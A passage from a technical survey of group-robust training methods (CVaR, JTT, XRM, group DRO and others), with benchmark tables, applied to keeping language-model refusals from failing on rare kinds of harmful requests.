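For finite data and limited models, the result is weaker. If the model outputs a single number and the loss is differentiable, any stationary point of the robust objective is also a stationary point of average-loss training with a loss that penalises large errors more heavily. A language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, so the theorem does not apply as stated, but the reasoning probably carries over because the worst-case weight of an example depends on its loss. With the chi-square objective, training in effect minimises the square of ℓ − η on examples whose loss ℓ exceeds the threshold η. This can lead to a different model than minimising the average of ℓ, but the extra weight goes to high-loss examples, which may or may not come from a fragile group.

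Hu and colleagues attribute all three results to letting the weights differ between any two examples. They propose that the user supply groups and that every example in a group get the same weight. They compared the methods 12 times on eight datasets, using linear models and measuring error under the worst reweighting of the user's groups. Training with separate weights for each example did worse than average-loss training in nine comparisons, sometimes only slightly. Training with grouped weights did better than average-loss training in 11.

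### Groups that a simple rule can describe

A developer without group labels can still restrict the weights by protecting only groups that some limited class of functions can pick out. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, make this precise for yes-or-no predictions. For refusals, let f(x) be the probability that the model refuses request x, and let y(x) be 1 if it should refuse and 0 if it should not. Let C be a class of test functions with values between −1 and 1. The model is multiaccurate up to an error ε if

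$$\mathbb{E}\left[c(x)\,\big(f(x) - y(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C.$$

If C contains the function that is 1 for requests framed as fiction and 0 for all others, together with its negative, the model's refusal rate in that group cannot be far from the correct rate. The model could still refuse the wrong requests. To bound the error rate, Kim and colleagues assume that the group has a share of at least γ and that some c in C comes within τ, on average, of a function that gives the correct answer inside the group (coded as −1 or 1) and is zero outside it. The group's error rate is then at most 2(ε + τ)/γ. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% for a group with a 5% share, ε + τ must be at most 0.0025. C therefore has to contain a function that both recognises the group and decides its cases almost perfectly.

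C cannot contain every function, because the model would then have to learn the right answer to every input, which is impossible from a small sample. A more complex C requires more labelled examples. With enough examples, the algorithm trains an auditor, such as a linear regression, to predict the model's errors. Whenever the auditor succeeds, the algorithm corrects the model's predictions and repeats the audit.

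Kim and colleagues tried this on a network that classified faces by gender, using 855 labelled faces for the audit. The error rate for dark-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%, although the auditor had no labels for skin colour. An auditor can find a group only if the representation it works from preserves what the group's members share. Here it used a compressed representation of each image, produced by a separate network. When it used features from the classifier's own second-to-last layer instead, the error rate fell only to 17.0%.

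Adversarially reweighted learning applies a similar restriction during training. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train a second model, the adversary, to give high scores f_φ(x, y) to examples on which the main model has a high loss. The weight of example i is

$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j, y_j)},$$

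and the main model minimises the weighted loss. Every example keeps a weight of at least 1. A simple adversary cannot single out individual examples, only regions that it can describe, and on their small datasets a linear adversary worked best.

In the example with 50 mislabelled prompts, suppose the fragile prompts are all framed as fiction and the labelling mistakes are scattered at random. A simple rule can pick out the fiction prompts, which have a mean loss of 1.2. Any large group that such a rule picks out from the other 950 will have a mean loss of about 0.25, because the mistakes are diluted. An adversary that depends only on the prompt would therefore give more weight to the fragile group. If the mistakes all came from one topic, it would give more weight to them instead. An adversary that also takes the target answer as input, as in the original method, might learn to favour harmful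 requests with helpful answers, which would put the weight on the mistakes.

Lahoti and colleagues scored each model on how well it ranked positive cases above negative ones, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. On census data about income, the smallest group's score was 0.875 with average-loss training, 0.933 with the chi-square method and 0.942 with their own method. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the worst group's score fell from 0.674 with average-loss training to 0.658 with their method. A linear model could predict race from the other data with 90% accuracy in the census data but only 61% in COMPAS, where the labels are also known to be noisy.

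Gourabathina and colleagues correct the classifier only along the few directions in the network's representation in which its least confident answers vary most. With no group information, this method gave the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets.

### What the developer must know in advance

All these methods reweight existing examples, so they can protect a fragile kind of request only if it is in the safety data. For CVaR and the chi-square objective, the developer also needs a lower limit on the group's share of the data and an upper limit on the share of bad labels. If the smallest group is 5% of the data and at most 3% of labels are bad, CVaR at 8% leaves room for that whole group even if the bad labels have the highest losses. Lahoti and colleagues exceeded such a limit in a test of the chi-square method, with α set to 20% and labels flipped at random. It performed about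 as well as their own method until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, then deteriorated sharply.

Restricting the weights to simple rules replaces the limit on bad labels with the assumption that the rules can describe the fragile group but not the labelling mistakes. The developer cannot confirm this from the losses, so someone has to look at the examples that receive the most weight. The developer also cannot directly measure a hidden group's improvement without labels for it, a limitation that Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge.

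CVaR gives weight only to the requests with the highest loss during training. A refusal with low loss at release may not last, so CVaR may give no weight to the requests that later fine-tuning affects most.

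## Finding neglected groups through a model's errors

Upweighting by error gives more weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong, in the hope that they come from neglected groups. It can select these examples once, early in training, whereas CVaR reselects the highest-loss examples at every training step.

Using a model's errors to find neglected groups relies on the order in which networks learn. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained a network to read handwritten digits in a dataset where each digit had its own colour 99% of the time. On digits with unrelated colours, its accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on such digits. When the task was to name the colour instead, the same correlation did no harm. A misleading cue seems to matter only if it is easier to learn than the right answer. The loss on digits with the usual colour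 fell to nearly zero early in training, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it fell. Between those two falls, many of the network's errors are on the exceptions.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, built a simple method on this observation, known as JTT:

1. Train a first model on the average loss for a limited time T.
2. Collect the error set E, which contains every training example that this model gets wrong.
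3. Train a final model on the average loss, with each example in E repeated λ times and every other example included once.

The final model therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta).$$

With λ = 1 this is ordinary training. The first model's training time T has to be short because a large network eventually fits every training example, which would leave the error set E empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data and lower outside that range.

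Suppose the 1,000 harmful prompts in the earlier example are training data, and the first model fails on 19 of the 950 common ones and 30 of the 50 rare ones. The error set then has 49 prompts. With λ = 10, the final model trains on 1,441 prompts, counting repeats, and 320 of them are rare. The share of rare prompts has risen from 5% to 22%, although the algorithm used no group labels.

Learning from Failure, the method that Nam and colleagues proposed a year earlier, trains two networks side by side and makes one of them biased on purpose. The biased network uses a loss called generalised cross-entropy,

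$$\frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where p is the probability it gives to the right answer and q is a constant between 0 and 1. This multiplies the usual gradient by p^q, so the examples that the network already fits well have more influence and the exceptions have less. The main network trains on the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

where ℓ_B is the biased network's loss on the example and ℓ_D is the main network's. If the biased network has a loss of 2.0 and the main one a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.4, it is 0.2.

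These weights change throughout training, whereas JTT fixes its error set before training the final model. JTT also needs no special loss for the first model, only early stopping.

### How much worst-group accuracy improved

Liu and colleagues compared five methods on the three datasets described earlier and on CivilComments, where the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic and the misleading cue is the mention of a demographic identity. The CivilComments data is divided into 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy on test data.

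| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Only group DRO had group labels for the training data. JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO across the datasets, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues had to give group DRO four cruder groups, since it cannot handle overlapping ones. They also note that balancing the labels does about as well on that dataset.

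The baseline may also have been undertuned, which could account for much of the 75%. When Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings, average-loss training came within 1.5 points of these JTT results on both Waterbirds and CelebA, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different set-ups. JTT also lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.6% to 88.0%, compared with 92.9% for group DRO.

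### What the error set contains

After JTT had selected its error set, Liu and colleagues used the group labels to see which groups the examples came from. Recall is the share of the worst group that ends up in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of the training data | Worst group's share of the error set (precision) | Recall |
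|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

The error set contains most of the worst group, along with many other examples. On Waterbirds, it includes 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The published rates imply that it has about 257 images, more than half of them showing waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early model gets the waterbirds on water wrong because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds.

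Removing those images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, but replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. So on this dataset, the particular examples hardly matter as long as the group proportions stay the same. JTT is in effect a way of guessing the fixed group weights that, in Słowik and Bottou's view, can achieve most of what group DRO does. If the same holds for refusals, a developer could write new prompts of the kinds that appear in the error set instead of repeating the old ones.

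How pure the error set is depends on how closely the first model follows the cue. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive a formula for this. Suppose the cue agrees with the right answer in a share ρ of the examples, and the model's prediction follows the cue in all but a share ε of cases. Exceptions to the cue then make up

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

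of the model's errors. With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and ε = 0.02, this is 72%. With ε = 0.2 it is only 17%. In JTT's error set for Waterbirds, the two groups with a mismatched background made up about 46%. A language model whose refusals fail for many unrelated reasons would probably have a more diluted error set. Mislabelled examples dilute it too, since a model that has learned the right pattern will count them as errors.

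### Why CVaR did worse

CVaR and JTT both give extra weight to examples the model fits badly, without using group labels, yet CVaR improved on average-loss training much less than JTT did. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to how often each method chooses those examples. To test this, they ran a version of JTT on Waterbirds that recomputed the error set from the final model's mistakes every K passes through the data, and they retuned all the settings for each K.

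| Passes between updates | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| 30 | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| 20 | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 89.2% | 77.1% |

Updating the selection frequently lowers performance by 10 to 15 points compared with standard JTT. It also makes the method more like CVaR, which recomputes its selection at every step. The drop probably happens because the selected examples soon have a lower loss and fall out of the high-loss tail. Other examples then replace them, and they get no weight until their loss rises and they return.

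The composition of the tail fits this account. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land fluctuated between 1% and 10% of the tail during training, and at times the tail included as little as 20% of that group. JTT's selection included nearly 90% of the group throughout. On CelebA, the problem was the size of the tail. Blond men made up a slightly larger share of CVaR's selection than of JTT's, but the best α was only about 0.9%, so the tail could include just 13% of them. Liu and colleagues call the CVaR objective overly conservative because it protects against so many possible groups that much of the weight goes to examples from groups that were doing well. They leave open why a fixed selection works better in general.

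### Tuning still needs the groups

These methods compute their weights without group labels, but all the results above depend on group labels for choosing the settings. JTT's settings include T, λ, the learning rate and the regularisation strength. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on test data fell sharply.

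| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When JTT is tuned on average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy falls by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. Both results are then lower than the 72.6% and 47.2% that average-loss training reaches when tuned on the worst group. A developer who had group labels only for validation would do better to tune average-loss training with them than to run JTT without them. Liu and colleagues found that tuning on average accuracy tends to select weaker regularisation and longer training. It probably also favours settings that give little extra weight to the first model's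 errors, since upweighting them usually lowers average accuracy.

JTT does not need many labels. It still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. Knowing what to label is harder, because someone has to realise that the background matters before sorting images by it. Liu and colleagues concede that this may be difficult in real applications. A developer could easily label a hundred or so harmful prompts, but the labels would help only if they marked what makes refusals fragile.

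Choosing the wrong groups can do harm. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that performed better for one sex than the other. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. The classifier was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which appeared in different proportions of men's and women's images, and the gap disappeared when researchers balanced the test images for those. Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets, using a misleading cue that matched the label in 95% of one subgroup's examples and 80% of the other's. They trained 306 models, testing mitigation methods with up to 15 ways of dividing the data into groups. Some divisions led to worse results than no mitigation. They conclude that a gap between two groups is not a sufficient reason to use those groups for mitigation. Similarly,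 refusals in one category of harm could weaken more during later fine-tuning only because that category contains more role-play prompts, and giving more weight to the whole category would then be a poor remedy.

### Inferring the groups without labels

Later methods try to do without labels in tuning as well. The most successful on the standard datasets is cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Discovering Environments with XRM*. It trains two copies of a network, each on a random half of the data, so that every training example is new to one of them. If that copy confidently predicts a wrong answer, XRM may replace the example's label with the wrong answer. For n classes and a predicted probability p, the chance of replacement is

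$$\left(p - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

XRM trains two copies of a model on separate random halves of the data. Each copy also predicts the labels of the examples it wasn't trained on, and a label may be switched to that prediction, with a probability that rises with the copy's confidence p. With two classes, the probability of a switch is 80% at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0.5. The other copy then trains on the switched label. Over time, this makes both copies rely on whichever cue is easiest, until they get nearly all the exceptions wrong. XRM then divides the examples into those that both copies get right and those that at least one gets wrong. Combining this division with the class labels gives the groups for group DRO.

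Pezeshki and colleagues choose settings for the two copies by taking the run that ends with the most changed labels, assuming that each change is a sign of reliance on the misleading cue. XRM also infers groups for the validation examples, which the developer can use to tune the final model. Over the four datasets in the comparison above, group DRO averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy with XRM's groups and 80.5% with human ones. On a coloured-digit dataset, the figures were 69.7% with XRM's groups and 10.1% with human ones, so the groups people supply are not always the useful ones. The inferred groups are less dependable with other methods. On CivilComments, balancing by discarding examples gave 44.6% with XRM's groups and 71.1% with human ones.

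These methods replace group labels with an assumption that the easier pattern is the misleading one. Pezeshki and colleagues show what happens when this assumption is false, using digits whose shape and colour each predict the label imperfectly. In the test data, either shape or colour stays as reliable as in training, and the other becomes misleading. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Reliability in training | Still reliable in the test | Average-loss training | XRM with group DRO | Best possible |
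|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

Colour is easier to learn than shape. XRM helps when shape is the reliable feature but does serious damage when colour is. The training data are indistinguishable within each pair of rows, so no algorithm could determine from them alone which feature is reliable. In safety data, the easily learned feature might be the presence of alarming words. XRM would steer a model away from relying on them, which is right if later harmful requests use bland language but wrong if alarming words remain the best sign of harm.

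Extra information about each example can make it possible to identify the groups. *ZIN* (2022) assumes that each example has additional variables and learns a rule that uses them to divide the examples. It looks for the division under which a single classifier falls furthest short of the best classifier for each part, then trains a classifier to do well across the parts. It also gives conditions on the variables that are necessary and sufficient for this to work in a fairly general setting. For safety examples, the source or language of each prompt might work as such a variable, but only if it is related to the weakness.

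Garg and colleagues train a neural classification tree that gives easy and hard examples separate outputs. The tree starts with one output for each class. After a round of training, it splits each output into an "easy" branch for the examples it got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong, then trains again with the branches as labels. They tune the tree using the lowest validation accuracy among the inferred branches. The hard branches captured 74% of the waterbirds on land and 73% of the blond men in CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result still relies on some knowledge of the groups, because the creators of the validation set balanced it across them. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the minority's features are easy to learn, and they did not test it on language.

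*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not need group labels for its training data, but still uses them in its validation data. It measures how much closer each training example lies to the average representation of its own class than to that of the other class, and splits the data at the median. It trains a network to perform consistently across the two halves, then refits the last layer on the group-labelled validation data and uses the same data to choose between versions. This achieved 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA.

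Most of the improvement seems to come from the refitting. In a test on Waterbirds, four versions of the first stage differed by 12 points before refitting and by about one point after it. One version gave no weight to consistency, so the inferred halves had almost no influence, yet it reached 90.7%, compared with 90.3% for the standard version. Refitting on the training data, which has 56 waterbirds on land, gave only 73.8%, compared with 92.5% for the validation data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a group label for every training example and reaches 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. A small labelled set can evidently substitute for a large one if its labels mark the right groups.

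### When the neglected group itself changes

All these benchmarks test a model on the same groups it was trained on, in different proportions. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, also changed the makeup of the smallest group between training and testing. In their version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training and validation images wear glasses, but all of those in the test images do. In their version of CivilComments, toxic comments that mention Black people never also mention white people in training, but always do in the test.

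| Method | Group labels | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | None in training | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| XRM | None in training | 51.4% | 25.9% |
| Group DRO | All training data | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Shen and colleagues' method | Part of the validation data | 76.7% | 68.2% |

XRM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 89.1% in the original test but 51.4% in this one. On CivilComments, it was lower than that of average-loss training. Group DRO also did poorly, even though it had correct group labels. Shen and colleagues propose a method that learns to predict group membership while it trains the classifier, and adjusts both to do well on a small labelled validation set. It used group labels for 15% of the validation data on CelebA and 3% on CivilComments.

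This version of the test is closer to the position of a developer who trains on known harmful requests and then has to rely on the model to refuse new ones. It still leaves out later fine-tuning, which may remove refusals that an error set would miss because the first model learned them easily.

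## Why worst-group training overfits and becomes unstable

All the methods described so far use training losses to decide which examples or groups get more weight. But a large network can eventually fit every training example, including those from groups it later fails on. The losses then no longer show which group is weak, and extra weight has almost no effect. Even before that point, the losses can be misleading because they also depend on wrong labels and on which examples happen to be in each batch.

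### When the model fits every example

Training loss vanishes when a model fits every training example almost perfectly. If no example has a loss above 0.001, no group mean or weighted average can exceed 0.001 either, so the model is nearly optimal for the average loss, the worst-group loss and CVaR at once. Upweighting then changes little, because the gradient on a well-fitted example is close to zero even when multiplied by ten.

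Sagawa and colleagues showed this in 2019. They first trained networks to convergence with standard settings, then repeated the training with two kinds of strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. One was a penalty λ‖θ‖² on the size of the parameters, with λ raised from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other was early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy on training and test data.

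| Dataset | Regularisation | Average-loss training: train | Average-loss training: test | Group DRO: train | Group DRO: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
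| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, group DRO was no better than average-loss training on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI. Both methods fitted the worst group's training examples but failed on new ones. Strong regularisation forces a model to fit some examples badly, and the training objective determines which ones. Average-loss training fitted the small groups badly, so adding strong regularisation to it made worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds much lower. Group DRO kept training accuracy high on the small groups, and most of that accuracy carried over to test examples. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

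Waterbirds is a partial exception, because group DRO had a 17-point advantage there even though both models fitted all the training data. Two models with no training errors can still perform differently on new examples, but it is unclear whether the group weights can reliably steer training towards the better one.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that under certain conditions they cannot. Their result covers any algorithm that gives each example i a weight q_i at each step t and moves the parameters to lower the weighted average loss. Fixed weights, CVaR, the chi-square objective and group DRO all belong to this class. For a linear model that predicts θ·x and has a squared loss, one step is

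$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)} \left(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\right) x_i .$$

Every step adds some multiple of each input x_i to the parameters, and the weights affect only the size of those multiples. With two examples and three parameters, the parameters can move only within a plane through their starting point. The parameter settings that fit both examples form a line, which crosses that plane at a single point. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters must end at that point, whatever the weights were during training. The same holds for any number of examples, as long as their inputs are linearly independent.

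They checked this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five of 0 and one of 1. Average-loss training, fixed upweighting and group DRO all ended with the same parameters. Adding a weak penalty did not change that. With a penalty 100 times stronger, the methods no longer all ended with the same parameters, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

The proof extends to neural networks with a squared loss, under stronger assumptions:

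- The network is fully connected, and its layers are so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model.
- The weights settle down to constant values, all above zero.
- The learning rate is small and training continues indefinitely.

The difference between the reweighted network's predictions and those of a network trained on average loss then shrinks to zero as the layers get wider. CVaR may not meet the second condition, because it gives most examples no weight at any given step and keeps changing which examples it selects. For classification with the usual logistic loss, a linear model's parameters grow without limit, but its decision boundary still converges to one that does not depend on the example weights. No matching theorem exists for neural networks without regularisation.

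A penalty on the parameters helps worst-group training only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If a wide network's training loss still falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised average-loss training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. This agrees with experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, where the settings that helped group DRO also lowered its training accuracy.

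A language model is neither linear nor trained indefinitely on its safety examples, so the theorems do not strictly apply to it. They still indicate a risk, because a model can learn a stock refusal within about 100 steps. Zhai and colleagues recommend changing the data, the starting point or the loss function, none of which reweighting alters. One option is a loss that requires a larger confidence margin on small groups. Another is a loss that falls more slowly for well-fitted examples, which makes the final boundary of a linear classifier depend on the example weights.

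### Small groups that the model memorises

Regularisation narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, but not equally for every group. With the strong penalty, group DRO's gap on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for overfitting to each group's loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right),$$

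where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. Training therefore aims for a loss about 0.23 lower on the smallest group than on the largest. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA the worst group gained only 1.1 points. With C = 4, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones. The allowance cannot replace regularisation, because it is a constant and adds no gradient once the model fits everything.

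Upweighting a small group also trains the model repeatedly on the same few examples. If training draws equally often from the four groups in Waterbirds, the model sees each image of a waterbird on land about 21 times in a pass of 4,795 draws, but each image in the largest group only about once every three passes.

In a simulation, Idrissi and colleagues gave a linear classifier one misleading feature, one reliable feature and 1,200 features of random noise. When trained on average loss, the classifier relied on the misleading feature for the majority and used the noise to memorise the minority examples, so it failed on new minority examples. Upweighting the minority made the classifier use the reliable feature, but only if training stopped at the right time.

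One remedy is to hold out part of the training data for a second stage. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) first train the whole network on the average loss using the rest of the data, then retrain only the last layer with group DRO on the held-out part. They argue that memorised examples are poorly suited to the second stage because their gradients are tiny and the network represents them differently from new examples of the same group. The table compares worst-group accuracy. Where the data is split, 30% of the training set is kept for the second stage.

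| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 69.8% | 44.4% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Group DRO on the whole network, all data | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 70.5% |
| Last layer retrained on examples already seen | 75.2% | 69.2% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| Last layer retrained on unseen examples | 89.6% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Whole network retrained on unseen examples | 79.8% | 78.3% | 75.1% | 69.1% |

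Retraining on unseen examples gave worst-group accuracy 21 points higher on CelebA than retraining on examples the network had already seen. But when Nguyen and colleagues retrained the whole network on the unseen examples, it did much worse on both image datasets, presumably because the full network could memorise those examples too.

Splitting the data makes small groups even smaller. The 30% split contains only about 17 waterbirds on land, which was apparently enough to refit one layer. With a 5% split, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell to 63.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points across runs. A developer with a few dozen examples of a fragile kind of request would probably need to write more examples before splitting them.

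### Wrong labels and unstable training

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues found that the weight CVaR and the chi-square objective give to mislabelled examples is a direct cause of unstable training. They trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. With either objective, average and worst-group accuracy jumped up and down during training and stayed lower than with average-loss training. The training loss fell steadily, so the optimiser was working as intended.

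To test their explanation, they trained a model on the average loss, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. Training with CVaR and the chi-square objective then became stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, the instability returned, while average-loss training got only slightly worse. The label flips are stronger evidence than the removal step, which may also have thrown out correctly labelled examples that were just hard, as they acknowledge.

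Their remedy is to trim the tail before averaging it. At each step, the algorithm sorts the losses in the batch, ignores the highest fraction ε and applies the robust objective to the rest. For CVaR, if ℓ_(1) is the highest of n losses, ℓ_(2) the next highest and so on, the trimmed objective is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=m+1}^{m+k} \ell_{(i)}, \qquad m = \varepsilon n, \quad k = \alpha(1-\varepsilon)n,$$

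when m and k are whole numbers.

In the earlier example with 50 mislabelled and 50 fragile prompts among 1,000, CVaR at 5% put all its weight on the mislabelled ones. Trimming 5% first removes the mislabelled prompts, so all the weight goes to fragile ones, but trimming 10% removes both groups. If all the labels had been correct, trimming 5% would have removed the 50 fragile prompts instead.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for each method at its best settings. These experiments used 16 overlapping groups for CelebA and for CivilComments, so the results can't be compared with those in earlier tables.

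| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| Trimmed CVaR | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Trimmed chi-square | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

Trimming improved every result, though some of the differences are within the error margins. It made training steadier, but training was still unstable. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy from one pass to the next was 21.5 points for CVaR, 16.8 for trimmed CVaR and 8.6 for average-loss training.

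The same dataset leaves little margin for error in choosing ε. Worst-group accuracy rose as Zhai and colleagues increased ε to 0.5%, then fell. They suspect that about 0.5% of the labels are wrong, which could explain the peak. But the smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the data, so the decline could also mean that trimming had begun to remove genuine members of small groups. The loss alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, for the same reason that it was not enough to separate planted images from a real minority.

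Their theoretical guarantee is also weak for small groups. If α is the smallest group's share and σ² is an upper limit on the mean squared loss over correctly labelled data, the worst-group loss is at most the larger of

$$3 \times \text{trimmed CVaR} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}} .$$

With σ = 1, a smallest group of 5% and trimming of 1%, the second quantity is about 6, so the bound allows a group loss far above the typical loss. For safety data, having people check the highest-loss examples may be more practical than discarding them automatically. Reviewers can usually recognise a wrong target answer easily, and they can keep examples that are fragile but correct.

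### Step size and stopping time

Group DRO can also become unstable when every label is correct, because it updates the group weights from the losses in a small batch, which may contain only one or two examples of a rare group. Suppose two groups have equal average losses, and the difference between their batch losses varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 steps with η_q = 0.5, the logarithm of the ratio between their weights would typically have drifted by about 5, giving one group nearly 150 times the weight of the other. With η_q = 0.01, the ratio would typically be about 1.1. Real training partly corrects this drift, because the neglected group's loss rises and its weight then increases, but in the meantime the model may alternate between favouring one group and favouring the other. If η_q is too small, the weights hardly change and group DRO becomes ordinary balancing.

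The range of penalties that work can also be narrow. On CelebA, group DRO needed a stronger penalty than usual, but Nguyen and colleagues found that the method failed completely at λ = 1, the value that had worked on Waterbirds. They suggest that a penalty this strong destabilises the alternating updates of the model and the group weights.

Training for too long is also risky. On Waterbirds, group DRO's validation accuracy became erratic after about 100 passes through the data, while its training accuracy stayed near 100%. Idrissi and colleagues found that group DRO's worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined. With its best settings for Waterbirds, training stopped after an average of six passes, compared with 257 for average-loss training. When they allowed neither early stopping nor a strong penalty, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 10.3 points over four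 datasets. Average-loss training lost nearly as much, 9.4 points, so most methods depend on good settings.

The two studies of CVaR on CelebA found different best sizes for the tail. Liu and colleagues chose an α of about 0.9%, while the best value in *DORO* was 10%, more than ten times the smallest group's share. The studies used different networks and groups, but a developer could not have predicted either value from the size of the smallest group alone.

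### Do simpler methods do as well?

Balancing the groups can do about as well as group DRO on these older benchmarks, as the earlier results for CelebA and Waterbirds suggested. Across Idrissi and colleagues' four datasets, discarding examples until all groups were the same size averaged 78.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 80.5% for group DRO, and the whole difference came from MultiNLI. A pass through the data took 5 minutes with the smaller, balanced dataset and 39 minutes with group DRO. Balancing only the classes, which needs no group labels in training, averaged 76.2%, compared with 74.1% for JTT.

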